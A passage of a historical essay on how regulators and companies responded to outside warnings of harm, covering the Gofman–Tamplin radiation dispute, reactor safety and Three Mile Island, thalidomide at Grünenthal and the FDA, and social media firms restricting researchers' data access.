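Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the Commission-funded Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, rejected Sternglass's figure too. He thought antibiotics and living standards explained most of the pattern. But he calculated that fallout could have caused up to 4,000 infant deaths, about a hundredth of Sternglass's total, and up to 8,000 fetal deaths.

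John Totter, who ran the Commission's biology division, encouraged Tamplin to publish the criticism of Sternglass in *Environment*, a magazine with many general readers, but suggested sending the new estimate to a technical journal where expert referees would check it. Totter had scientific objections, including that experiments on mice and dogs seemed to contradict Tamplin, and a new estimate may need referees more than a criticism of somebody else's. But both parts of the paper depended on Tamplin's judgement about why babies die, and Totter asked for referees only for the part that might alarm people. Tamplin refused, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the criticism and the estimate together in December 1969.

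### Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimate

By then Tamplin and his superior, John Gofman, had turned to nuclear power stations. Federal guidelines allowed an average public exposure of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, on top of natural and medical radiation. In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin told an engineering conference that if the whole country received the permitted dose, about 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year. They wanted the limit cut at least tenfold.

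Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, reconstructs the calculation:

1. A dose of 0.17 rads a year adds up to about 5 rads over 30 years.
2. Each rad raises the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rads raise it by 5%.
3. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans got cancer each year, and 5% of 280 is 14.
4. Among some 100 million people over 30, that makes 14,000 extra cases a year.

They added 2,000 cases because children are more sensitive to radiation, which brought their estimate to 16,000, according to Calabrese. Later they decided that 50 rads, not 100, would double the cancer rate, so they doubled their estimate to 32,000.

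The 1% figure came from people who had received large doses, typically around 100 rads. To apply it to power stations, Gofman and Tamplin used the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so no dose is completely safe. They also assumed that a dose spread over 30 years does as much harm as a sudden one, and that radiation increases every kind of cancer by the same percentage.

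The permitted dose was based on concern about genetic damage, not on a study of cancer. According to Calabrese, a panel of geneticists recommended in 1956 that people receive no more than 10 rems of man-made radiation in 30 years, to protect future generations. Officials set aside half of that for medical X-rays and divided the other 5 rems by 30 to get a yearly limit.

### The Commission's reply

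The Commission rejected the claim that its standards were inadequate, most publicly in *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970), which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published that September. Walker summarises several objections its staff had already raised. They argued that small doses over a long period were probably less harmful than a single large one, and that other experts had looked at the same data and judged the risk much lower. They also saw no way for the whole population to receive a dose close to the limit, which applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant.

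This last objection was the strongest. The *Physics Today* editorial *Clean Air Misunderstanding* (1970) noted that reactors were running at about a hundredth of the permitted level. By Gofman and Tamplin's own method, that would cause about 320 cancers a year instead of 32,000, even if every American lived next to a reactor. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the plants running, under construction or planned would together cause less than one extra case a year.

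This was important information for anyone who had read that nuclear power was about to kill thousands of people. But Gofman and Tamplin had admitted from the start that nobody was receiving anything like 0.17 rads from nuclear power. They were objecting to the limit. A factory that emits only a hundredth of what the law allows is fairly clean, but the law could also be much stricter at little cost.

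The Commission's own regulatory staff were proposing even deeper cuts to radiation limits than Gofman and Tamplin were, until the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress, blocked them in early 1970. Walker says the staff who criticised the two scientists seemed unaware of this. The Commission was therefore telling the public that there was no case for lower limits while some of its own officials were arguing for them.

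Other replies had little to do with the evidence. Totter told a newspaper that Gofman and Tamplin could not raise new questions because they had done no experiments of their own. This form of the objection about standing was weak because the two sides disagreed about how to interpret existing data. A manager at Livermore heavily edited a paper that Tamplin was due to give in December 1969. By July 1970, eleven of the twelve people on Tamplin's staff had been moved to other work. The Commission blamed budget cuts, but Walker, who is often harsh about the two critics, concludes that the staff moves were retaliation. Seaborg had argued against firing Gofman and Tamplin and wanted to answer them in public debate.

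Gofman and Tamplin were no better at keeping to the evidence. Gofman said none of the Commission's officials had a shred of honesty, and told a physicist who disagreed with him that he must be an idiot. Tamplin wrongly claimed that federal standards assumed a safe threshold.

### Who was right about radiation

Robert Finch, the secretary of health, education and welfare, also chaired the Federal Radiation Council, which set the radiation guidelines. In January 1970 he wrote to Senator Edmund Muskie that Gofman and Tamplin's figures were overestimates, not the minimum values they claimed. But he accepted that their approach was similar in principle to that of the expert bodies, which also assumed a linear relationship between dose and harm because it was prudent. He thought researchers had learned enough in ten years to justify a review. The surgeon general passed the letter on in February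 so that work could begin (Steinfeld, 1970).

Finch disputed the number and still acted on the question.

The Commission changed its position before the review was finished. In June 1971 it proposed that plants should expose someone living at the boundary to no more than about 5 millirems (thousandths of a rem) a year. This was a design target that left the formal limit for an individual in force, but in practice it was a hundredfold reduction. The head of regulation denied that it was a response to Gofman and Tamplin. Walker points out that the Commission had started tightening its rules before the dispute, but doubts that it would have defied the Joint Committee and much of the industry without pressure from its critics. The Commission also wanted to act before the new Environmental Protection Agency did.

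The National Academy of Sciences published the review in 1972 as *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*. The committee wanted standards based as far as possible on estimates of risk and on costs and benefits. In the chapter on cancer, *Somatic Effects of Ionizing Radiation*, it called the linear model the only workable way to estimate the risk to a population. It thought the model might well overstate the harm from small, slow doses, and it could not rule out that such doses were harmless. It also thought the model could understate the harm, because large doses can kill cells that would otherwise have become cancerous. It rejected Gofman and Tamplin's assumption that the same dose doubles the rate of every cancer.

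The committee's best estimate was that exposing the whole country to the permitted dose would cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year, within a range of roughly 3,000 to 15,000. It called the existing guideline unnecessarily high because society could get the benefits of nuclear technology with much smaller doses. Gofman and Tamplin seemed to have been right that the limit was too high but to have overstated the number of cancers. Part of the gap arose because they counted cases, while the committee counted deaths.

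Gofman and Tamplin's estimate looks better now than it did then. Calabrese notes that about a decade after they first made it, leading expert groups put the risk about ten times lower. But in 2006, after many more years of following the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, another Academy committee estimated that about one person in 100 would develop cancer from a dose of 10 rems. If 200 million Americans each received 0.17 rems a year, that rate would give about 34,000 cases a year, slightly more than Gofman and Tamplin's higher estimate. Some of this agreement is luck, because they had assumed the wrong pattern across different cancers. The 2006 estimate also uses a linear model for most cancers.

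Calabrese rejects the linear model. He thinks Gofman and Tamplin exploited public fear to get politicians to accept an unproven theory, instead of submitting their work to other scientists. He has a point about their methods, since they wrote 14 papers in about three weeks to prepare for a congressional hearing. But they did not invent the linear model, which the 1956 panel had used for genetic damage.

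Dyson defended Gofman and Tamplin's reasoning in a Physics Today letter, *In defense of Gofman and Tamplin*. He explained that cancer studies so far were consistent with a linear relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk, and that a small dose could do a large population serious harm that no one could detect statistically. Gofman and Tamplin wanted safety standards to assume such harm until there was good evidence against it. This is a reasonable policy even if the linear model turns out to be wrong, provided the stricter standard costs little.

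### Emergency cooling

Other critics worried more about accidents. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because its fuel is still highly radioactive. If a large pipe bursts and the cooling water escapes, the core can overheat within minutes and begin to melt unless more water reaches it. Emergency core cooling systems are supposed to supply that water.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model with an electrically heated core about nine inches high. In six tests, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without cooling the core. The Commission issued interim rules in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which began among staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized them sharply the following month.

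Officials replied that the model was too unlike a real reactor to show how one would behave. The objection was valid, and later tests supported it. But nobody had tested emergency cooling in a full-size reactor, and the Commission relied on computer programs that engineers had checked against small experiments. The same objection therefore weakened the Commission's own grounds for confidence in emergency cooling.

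The Commission opened public hearings in January 1972, expecting them to last a few weeks. They ran until July 1973 and included about 125 days of testimony. Opponents could easily say that the Union's Henry Kendall, a particle physicist, and his colleague Daniel Ford, who had studied economics, knew little about reactors. But much of their best evidence came from engineers at the Commission's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied reactor fuel at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, testified that he and a number of colleagues had doubts about the interim rules.

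The Commission's own experts had been raising those doubts too, so if officials gave the doubts too little weight, it can't have been only because outsiders raised them. Officials may have resisted the doubts because they threatened plants the Commission had already licensed or was about to license. The hearings helped by requiring the Commission's experts to answer questions in public, which made their disagreements much harder to overlook.

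In December 1973 the Commission issued stricter rules for emergency cooling systems. It lowered the highest temperature that the fuel's metal casing could reach in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and limited how much of the casing could corrode. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought this was not enough. Engineers in Idaho began tests on a small working reactor in December 1978, and found that the emergency water reached the core and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. The Union had been right that the Commission hadn't shown the systems would work, but they were probably better than the Union had feared.

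### Hanauer's memo and Hendrie's reply

During the hearings, one of the Commission's senior safety advisers questioned another part of the reactor, the pressure-suppression containment. A containment is the strong building or steel shell that keeps radioactive material in if the reactor leaks. In the pressure-suppression type, steam from a broken pipe passes through a pool of water or a bed of ice and condenses. This keeps the pressure down, so the builder can make the containment smaller and cheaper. But if some steam bypasses the water or ice, the pressure may rise higher than the containment can withstand.

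In September 1972 Stephen Hanauer recommended that the Commission discourage pressure-suppression containment designs and, after perhaps two years, stop accepting them for new plants. He thought their safety disadvantages outweighed the savings.

Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, replied a few days later that banning pressure-suppression containments was attractive in some ways. He agreed that ordinary containments were simpler and avoided the bypass problem. But he said that the whole nuclear field had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". He said a reversal would cast doubt on plants already running and prevent the Commission from licensing others under review.

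Hendrie was appealing to necessity, and the drawbacks he described were real. But in his short memo he gave no estimate of how likely such a containment was to fail. He also treated the ban's threat to existing plants as a reason against it, even though those were the plants that would be unsafe if the design was dangerous.

Hanauer was an insider, and Hendrie didn't dismiss him as unqualified or hostile, so their exchange is poor evidence about how the Commission treated outsiders. It does suggest that outsiders would have found it hard to get the same idea accepted. After the memos became public in 1978, regulatory staff reviewed the design again and judged it acceptable.

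The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 had pressure-suppression containments, which failed to keep the radioactive material in. But a tsunami had knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors, and that would have severely tested any containment. The disaster is therefore weak evidence about whether Hendrie's decision was reasonable in 1972.

### The Rasmussen study

In 1972 the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a large study of the chance of a serious reactor accident. His team listed ways an accident could begin, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined these estimates into the probability of a whole chain of failures. The final report appeared in October 1975, after Congress had split the Commission and given its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

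Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The short summary for general readers compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers. It put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as the chance of a meteor doing so. The comparison left out cancer deaths that would come years later.

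The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics said the Reactor Safety Study greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group to review the study under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included both a former head of the government's reactor-safety research and Frank von Hippel, a physicist known for criticising the industry.

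In its 1978 report, Lewis's group praised Rasmussen's method as an important advance, but could not say whether his estimates were too high or too low, and thought he had greatly understated the uncertainty. It called the summary a poor description of the full report and said that people had misused it. In January 1979 the regulators withdrew their endorsement of the summary. They were slow to act, since outside critics had made similar complaints for years, but they did choose a panel that was willing to embarrass them.

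The group also noticed that regulators had neglected one of the study's warnings. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed a lot to the risk, yet research and regulation still concentrated on other dangers, especially large pipe breaks. The industry had quoted the reassuring comparison with meteors far more than it had acted on this finding.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a fault in the pumps shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow, and about half of the core melted.

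The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak, unlike the accident that the Union of Concerned Scientists had spent most of the Atomic Energy Commission's hearings discussing. Emergency cooling failed because operators turned it down. The containment held and little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission expected the radiation to cause either no cancers or too few to detect.

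The accident was still evidence against Rasmussen's estimate. American power reactors had run for about 400 years in total. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 2% if meltdowns happened once in 20,000 years of operation, and about 18% if they happened once in 2,000. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher rate. This slightly overstates the evidence, because only part of the core melted, but anyone undecided between the two rates should have moved a long way towards the higher one.

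Kemeny's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded in October 1979 that equipment had started the accident but that people had made it serious, through poor training, confusing control rooms and unclear procedures. It put much of the blame on attitudes in the industry and among its regulators. After years without a known injury to the public, their belief that reactors were safe enough had become a conviction, and they had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. The commission wanted them to regard nuclear power as inherently dangerous and to keep asking whether their precautions were sufficient.

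The industry had warning of this accident from its own plants and staff. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote memos in early 1978 urging the company to send operators clearer instructions. Other staff raised questions about his advice that nobody resolved, and the company had not sent the instructions when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island.

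Congress had separated regulation from promotion in 1975, but the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had kept many of the old Commission's staff and habits. Kemeny's commission found signs that the regulators still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Carter replaced the regulators' chairman, Joseph Hendrie, in December 1979.

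## Grünenthal and the early reports on thalidomide

Babcock & Wilcox had a regulator, but West Germany had no general law on medicines when the German company Chemie Grünenthal put the sedative thalidomide on sale on 1 October 1957. Manufacturers decided for themselves how to test a new drug, and nobody required them to check whether it could harm an unborn child, according to *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall* (2017), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Anyone could buy the drug, sold as Contergan, without a prescription.

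Thalidomide damaged the nerves of some adults who took it for months, and it deformed the babies of some women who took it early in pregnancy. Doctors told Grünenthal about nerve damage in 1959, but none of them published a suspicion that the drug harmed babies until late 1961. So even if the company was dishonest about nerve damage in its replies, it might have been honest about the risk to babies.

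### Why thalidomide looked safe

The belief that thalidomide was harmless came largely from tests on mice. In 1956 three Grünenthal scientists, including the research director Heinrich Mückter, reported that mice survived doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone, a common sedative, killed half of them. If people reacted the same way, thalidomide would be safer than the sleeping pills then in use, which could easily be fatal in an overdose.

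But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and the scientists never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. *The History of Thalidomide* concludes that the mice survived because they hadn't absorbed the drug. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Britain under licence, suggested this possibility when he published his own tests. He later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just started selling for children, and found it highly toxic.

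Scientists at some other companies tested their drugs more thoroughly. A 1954 report on meprobamate, another sedative, described feeding it to rats for 15 months, mating them and examining their young. Nobody gave thalidomide to a pregnant animal before women took it. A test on rats might have revealed the danger, but only to someone who noticed small litters, because thalidomide kills rat fetuses more often than it deforms them.

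### Nerve damage

From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness. That October, a neurologist named Voss told the company about three patients who had taken Contergan for a year and developed polyneuritis, an inflammation of many nerves. He worried that the drug might be poisoning them. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

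This was untrue, because the company had been receiving such complaints for six months. Whoever wrote the reply may have seen the complaints and concealed them, or may have carelessly failed to ask the sales staff.

In an internal document dated 14 April 1960, Mückter acknowledged that the company was getting more and more reports of side effects, along with letters from doctors and pharmacists who wanted Contergan put on prescription. He wrote that "everything must be done" to prevent a prescription requirement, because a substantial part of the company's turnover came from sales over the counter. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) quotes the passage and notes that Contergan brought in almost half of Grünenthal's turnover that year.

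Mückter was writing about sales, not about whether the reports were true. He may have thought the doctors were mistaken, in which case he was discounting a danger rather than hiding one he believed in. But doctors who prescribed Contergan needed to know about the reports, whatever Mückter thought of them, and Grünenthal did not add the side effects to the drug's instructions until 1961.

Two weeks after Mückter's note, Voss described his three cases at a congress in Düsseldorf, and many other doctors then reported similar ones. The neurologist Frenkel submitted a paper on 20 patients to a medical journal. Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it, but he refused. The paper did not appear until May 1961, for reasons that remain unclear. Grünenthal could have attempted a rebuttal, for instance by comparing long-term users of Contergan with people who took other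 sleeping pills. Instead, it asked Frenkel to withhold his cases, which made it harder to find out whether he was right.

On 31 December 1960, before Voss had published, the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire, Scotland. Florence asked whether thalidomide was to blame for the symptoms of four patients who had taken it for between eighteen months and two years. They had marked tingling, first in the feet and then in the hands, and were unsteady on their legs. They improved when they stopped taking the drug but did not fully recover. Grünenthal learned little from the letter that it hadn't already heard from Voss and others, but now any doctor could read about the problem.

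By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage linked to long-term use. That month, nineteen months after Voss's warning, Grünenthal applied to make Contergan prescription-only. Some West German states agreed, but others still saw no need.

Requiring prescriptions earlier might have done little to protect pregnant women. Swedish patients needed a prescription from the start, yet thalidomide deformed more than 100 Swedish children. A frank warning about nerve damage in 1959 might have helped more, because doctors would have been less likely to consider thalidomide gentle enough for anyone.

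### The first suspicions about babies

The link with birth defects was much harder to see. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a baby with *phocomelia*, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are very short or missing. He found no similar case in the German literature, and he did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken a flu remedy containing thalidomide. Early in 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, asked one affected family what drugs the mother had taken during the pregnancy. They listed ten, and Contergan was not among them.

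In August 1961 another paediatrician, Weicker, found that Contergan came up in 5 of the 20 cases he had collected. He dropped the idea that the drug was the cause because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely and had no such epidemic.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had already noticed a connection. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he saw three babies with similarly malformed limbs at a hospital where he had never seen one before. The only drug in the notes of all three mothers was Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide. If one in ten of the hospital's pregnant patients took it, the chance that all three mothers had done so by coincidence would be 1 in 1,000. McBride was looking for anything the mothers had in common, but even if he could have blamed 20 other equally common drugs, the chance of finding such a match would be only about 1 in 50.

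The hospital stopped using the drug on 13 June. McBride told Distillers' Australian representatives, who assured him they would pass on his concern, but according to *The History of Thalidomide* it reached London only on 21 November. Somebody may have discounted the warning or mislaid it. McBride also asked a professor of pharmacology in Sydney, who had no commercial interest in the drug, for animal tests. The professor refused twice because he thought three babies were too little evidence to justify the expense.

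McBride had warned Distillers, so as far as the published record shows, the important warning to Grünenthal about birth defects came from Lenz. In November he visited two more families and found that both mothers had taken Contergan. He told Weicker, who went back through his own cases and found 34 in which the mother had used the drug. Lenz telephoned Mückter on 15 November and sent a registered letter the next day.

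Ruthenberg writes that Mückter was reluctant to admit even knowing of reports of adverse effects, and that he was plainly lying. Mückter's note of April 1960 makes this hard to dispute, at least about nerve damage. The company told Lenz that its representatives would visit him within a few days. On 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published Lenz's suspicions, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug the next day.

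Eleven days isn't long to check a claim like this, and good scientists doubted it for months afterwards. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on the causes of birth defects, pointed out that some women who took thalidomide had healthy babies and some mothers of deformed babies said they had never taken it. It later turned out that the drug did its damage only during about two weeks early in pregnancy, and that some products contained it without naming it. Still, Grünenthal didn't need to settle the question before it stopped selling a sleeping pill, because women in those two weeks of pregnancy could be harmed while the company investigated.

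The withdrawal came too late for women who had already taken the drug while pregnant, and doctors recorded more than 900 new victims in 1962. The epidemic then stopped, which persuaded Warkany that the drug had caused it. Estimates of the number of affected children worldwide run to about 10,000.

### The documents released in 2012

Whether Grünenthal knew about birth defects before Lenz called is still in dispute. In 2012 lawyers for Lynette Rowe, an Australian woman born without arms or legs, filed extracts from the company's correspondence with a court in Victoria. As Coopes (2012) reports in *Thalidomide maker 'ignored birth defects for years'*, Rowe's lawyers alleged that doctors first warned the company of serious deformities in 1959. They also alleged that the company's own lawyers told it repeatedly in 1961 that it had been negligent in not warning doctors and consumers, and that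 some staff refused to take thalidomide about six months before the withdrawal.

Much of this evidence could concern nerve damage rather than deformities. A lawyer who knew only of the 1,300 patients with nerve damage might well have told the company that it had been negligent, and employees who had heard of those patients had good reason to avoid the drug. The alleged warnings about deformities are more serious, and they conflict with *The History of Thalidomide*, which says that nobody in Germany suspected the connection until November 1961. But that account relies mainly on what doctors published, and a private letter asking about one baby could easily have gone unrecorded.

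The Otago Daily Times' *Secret files expose thalidomide cover-up* describes a Grünenthal list showing that eight employees or members of their families had deformed children between 1959 and 1961. McBride thought that about 1.5% of all babies have congenital abnormalities, which would mean eight among some 530 births. That seems like a lot of births in three years for a company that had 900 employees in 1959 and 1,300 in 1961, although counting relatives makes the group larger. The date of the list matters more than this estimate, because a list compiled in 1960 would have given the company a reason to investigate, while one compiled in 1962 would show only how many families the drug had harmed.

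Michael Magazanik, one of Rowe's lawyers, read the company's papers in a German archive. In an interview with Freckelton in *Nazis, lies and spying private detectives*, he said that Grünenthal had denied and minimised the nerve damage, pressured journal editors and hired private detectives to spy on doctors. He also said the company told doctors thalidomide was safe in pregnancy without following up a single pregnant woman who took it. If he is right, the assurance was no evidence that the drug was safe, because a company that hadn't looked for harm would have said the same about a dangerous drug.

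Magazanik was on the opposing side and wrote a book about the case, so there is reason to check his quotations against the documents. No judge in the Australian case has done so. Diageo, which had taken over Distillers, settled with Rowe in 2012 and with the other Australian and New Zealand claimants for A$89 million in 2013.

Grünenthal refused to settle with Rowe and denied wrongdoing. It said its actions had been consistent with the scientific knowledge of the time and with 1950s industry standards for testing drugs before sale. The same year its chief executive, Harald Stock, apologised to the victims. He said the company's tests had failed to detect the hazard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apology from German thalidomide company after decades of silence* (2012). Both statements concern what Grünenthal did before 1957, and neither explains why it told Voss in 1959 that it had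 heard of no such side effects.

### A trial without a verdict

German prosecutors investigated Grünenthal for six and a half years. Several of its managers and scientists went on trial on 27 May 1968, charged with causing bodily harm and negligent killing. Magazanik says the defence brought witnesses to testify that nobody had proved thalidomide caused malformations, years after Somers had produced similar ones in rabbits.

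In April 1970 the company agreed to pay 100 million marks to the affected children. On 18 December the court in Aachen ended the proceedings without convicting or acquitting anyone. German law allows this when a defendant's guilt would be minor and the public has no interest in continuing, and the judges decided both conditions applied. They did accept that the drug had caused nerve damage and malformations. A law passed the following year set up a foundation to compensate the children and cancelled their claims against Grünenthal.

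The judges did not blame Grünenthal for failing to discover the nerve damage before 1957, since even a conscientious test might have missed it. In their view, though, a manufacturer should bear the risk while scientists are still unsure whether a drug is harmful, and must normally act on even a slight suspicion. By that standard, Grünenthal had later failed to tell doctors and patients about the suspected nerve damage in time or clearly enough.

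This is the closest thing to a judicial finding that Grünenthal mishandled the early warnings. It concerns nerve damage and doesn't establish that the company knew about the danger to babies. The judges also criticised the health authorities and the medical profession's drug commission for hesitating too long, so Grünenthal was not alone in giving the reports too little weight.

### Frances Kelsey's review

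In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency, reviewed the application and found it inadequate. One reason was that the drug put people to sleep but not animals, so the animal tests were a poor guide to its effects on patients.

In February 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter about his four patients. She asked Richardson-Merrell for more information about nerve damage, and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the war she had worked on research showing that rabbit fetuses could not break down quinine the way adult rabbits could, so she had reason to think a drug might be safe for a mother but harmful to her child. The nerve damage made her want to know what else the makers of this supposedly harmless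 drug had missed, though she didn't predict the deformities.

American law made Kelsey's task easier. Since 1938 it had required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could go ahead if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, but Kelsey could prevent this by finding the application incomplete, which she did repeatedly. Richardson-Merrell had to explain Florence's four cases without Kelsey first having to prove that thalidomide was dangerous. In West Germany, where the drug was already on sale as Contergan, doctors had to gather evidence against it while people went on taking it.

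Kelsey also had less to lose by taking the letter seriously. Richardson-Merrell pressed her hard for a decision, but her salary didn't depend on the answer, and she had never told anyone that thalidomide was safe. Mückter had co-written the paper that made the drug look safe, and his company got almost half its turnover from thalidomide.

Richardson-Merrell gave up seeking US approval in March 1962. According to Sydney University Press, thousands of deformed babies were born in West Germany and more than 150 in Canada, which had approved the drug, but almost none in the United States. Some Americans were harmed because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for trials, often without the patients' knowledge. More than a dozen of the malformations and stillbirths were among babies delivered by Ray Nulsen, an Ohio obstetrician. He had put his name to an article about the drug's use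 in late pregnancy that Richardson-Merrell's medical director had written.

Kelsey's caution would have been sound even if thalidomide had damaged only nerves, because American patients could already get other sleeping pills, though these were more dangerous in overdose. The same caution can harm patients when a drug has no substitute. Regulators may be blamed for years for approving a harmful medicine but seldom for delaying a good one, because patients who die waiting for it rarely know who is responsible.

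## Social media companies and outside research on harm

No American official had the power over social networks that Frances Kelsey had over Richardson-Merrell, which had to answer her questions before it could sell thalidomide in the United States. Researchers who suspected that Facebook harmed people had to rely on data the company chose to share, or find volunteers and collect their own.

A social media company can respond to outside research on harm by disputing the findings or by limiting researchers' access to data. Limiting access makes further findings less likely, whether or not they would have been correct. But the company may have good reasons to refuse access, because the data describe real people, most of whom never agreed to take part in a study.

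### Limits on access to data

In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed to volunteers, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The team used it to study whom political advertisers targeted and which political ads Facebook had failed to label. That October, Facebook told them to stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its other research tools.

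Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that it was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. It had reason to be nervous, because Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users from a researcher whose app Facebook had allowed. The Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over this in 2019. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company, now called Meta, to pay another $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. Meta plans to appeal.

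But privacy was a poor reason to shut out this team. Facebook told the news site Protocol that the people who had not consented were advertisers. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, read the extension's code and found that it did not collect volunteers' personal posts or information about their friends. Two days after the suspension, Samuel Levine, then head of the Commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the order had not required it to disable the accounts.

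Many journalists and academics used CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked how public posts spread. The company, by then called Meta, closed it in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, added comments and view counts, but researchers had to apply to use it, and journalists at commercial news organisations generally did not qualify. In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to get public data that European law entitles them to.

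In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit that had reported that hateful posts were flourishing after Elon Musk bought the company. X called the reports misleading, but it did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to show that they were false. Instead, it accused the Center of collecting data improperly and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. X may have been right that the Center's samples were unrepresentative, but it had ended free access to its data earlier in 2023, so few outsiders could afford to check.

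Researchers can get round some of these limits by opening accounts in the names of invented teenagers and recording what happens. Edelson and McCoy later studied Instagram's protections for teenagers with Arturo Béjar, who had worked on child safety at Meta. McCoy and Béjar were key witnesses when New Mexico took Meta to trial in 2026, and the study was cited at the trial, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). New Mexico's investigators had also created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, which drew a flood of sexual images and approaches from adults. Eisenstat writes in *For Meta, The Mask Is Off* that the investigators modelled their methods on tests that her and McCoy's research centre had run with the *Wall Street Journal*.

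### What Meta said and what its researchers found

At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said he believed Facebook had studied its effects on children. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". That September, the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

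Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* presents the executives' statements alongside those documents. In a 2019 presentation, Facebook's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In another survey, 17% of teenage girls said Instagram worsened their eating disorders. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

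Facebook replied that people were misreading the research, and on several points it was right. The "one in three" referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all girls. For the other eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook also said that only about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. Some of the other findings came from interviews with about 40 people. A girl who says Instagram makes her feel worse also can't know how she would feel without it.

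These are proper rebuttals, though the misleading "one in three" was the researchers' own wording. The rebuttals would have been more persuasive if Facebook had itself published the research. In August 2021 two senators asked for its studies of young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a letter that didn't include the studies and said it knew of no consensus about how much screen time is too much. That was probably true, but the senators had asked what the company had found. Mosseri may have sincerely thought that the effects were small, but withholding the studies from the senators was closer to concealment.

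Béjar testified in August 2026 that Meta's studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company acknowledged in public, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The internal and public figures could both be accurate. If a company truthfully reports that 1 view in 2,000 is of a post that breaks its rules, a teenager who looks at 2,000 posts a week will still see one such post a week, on average. Parents would probably find the weekly figure more useful.

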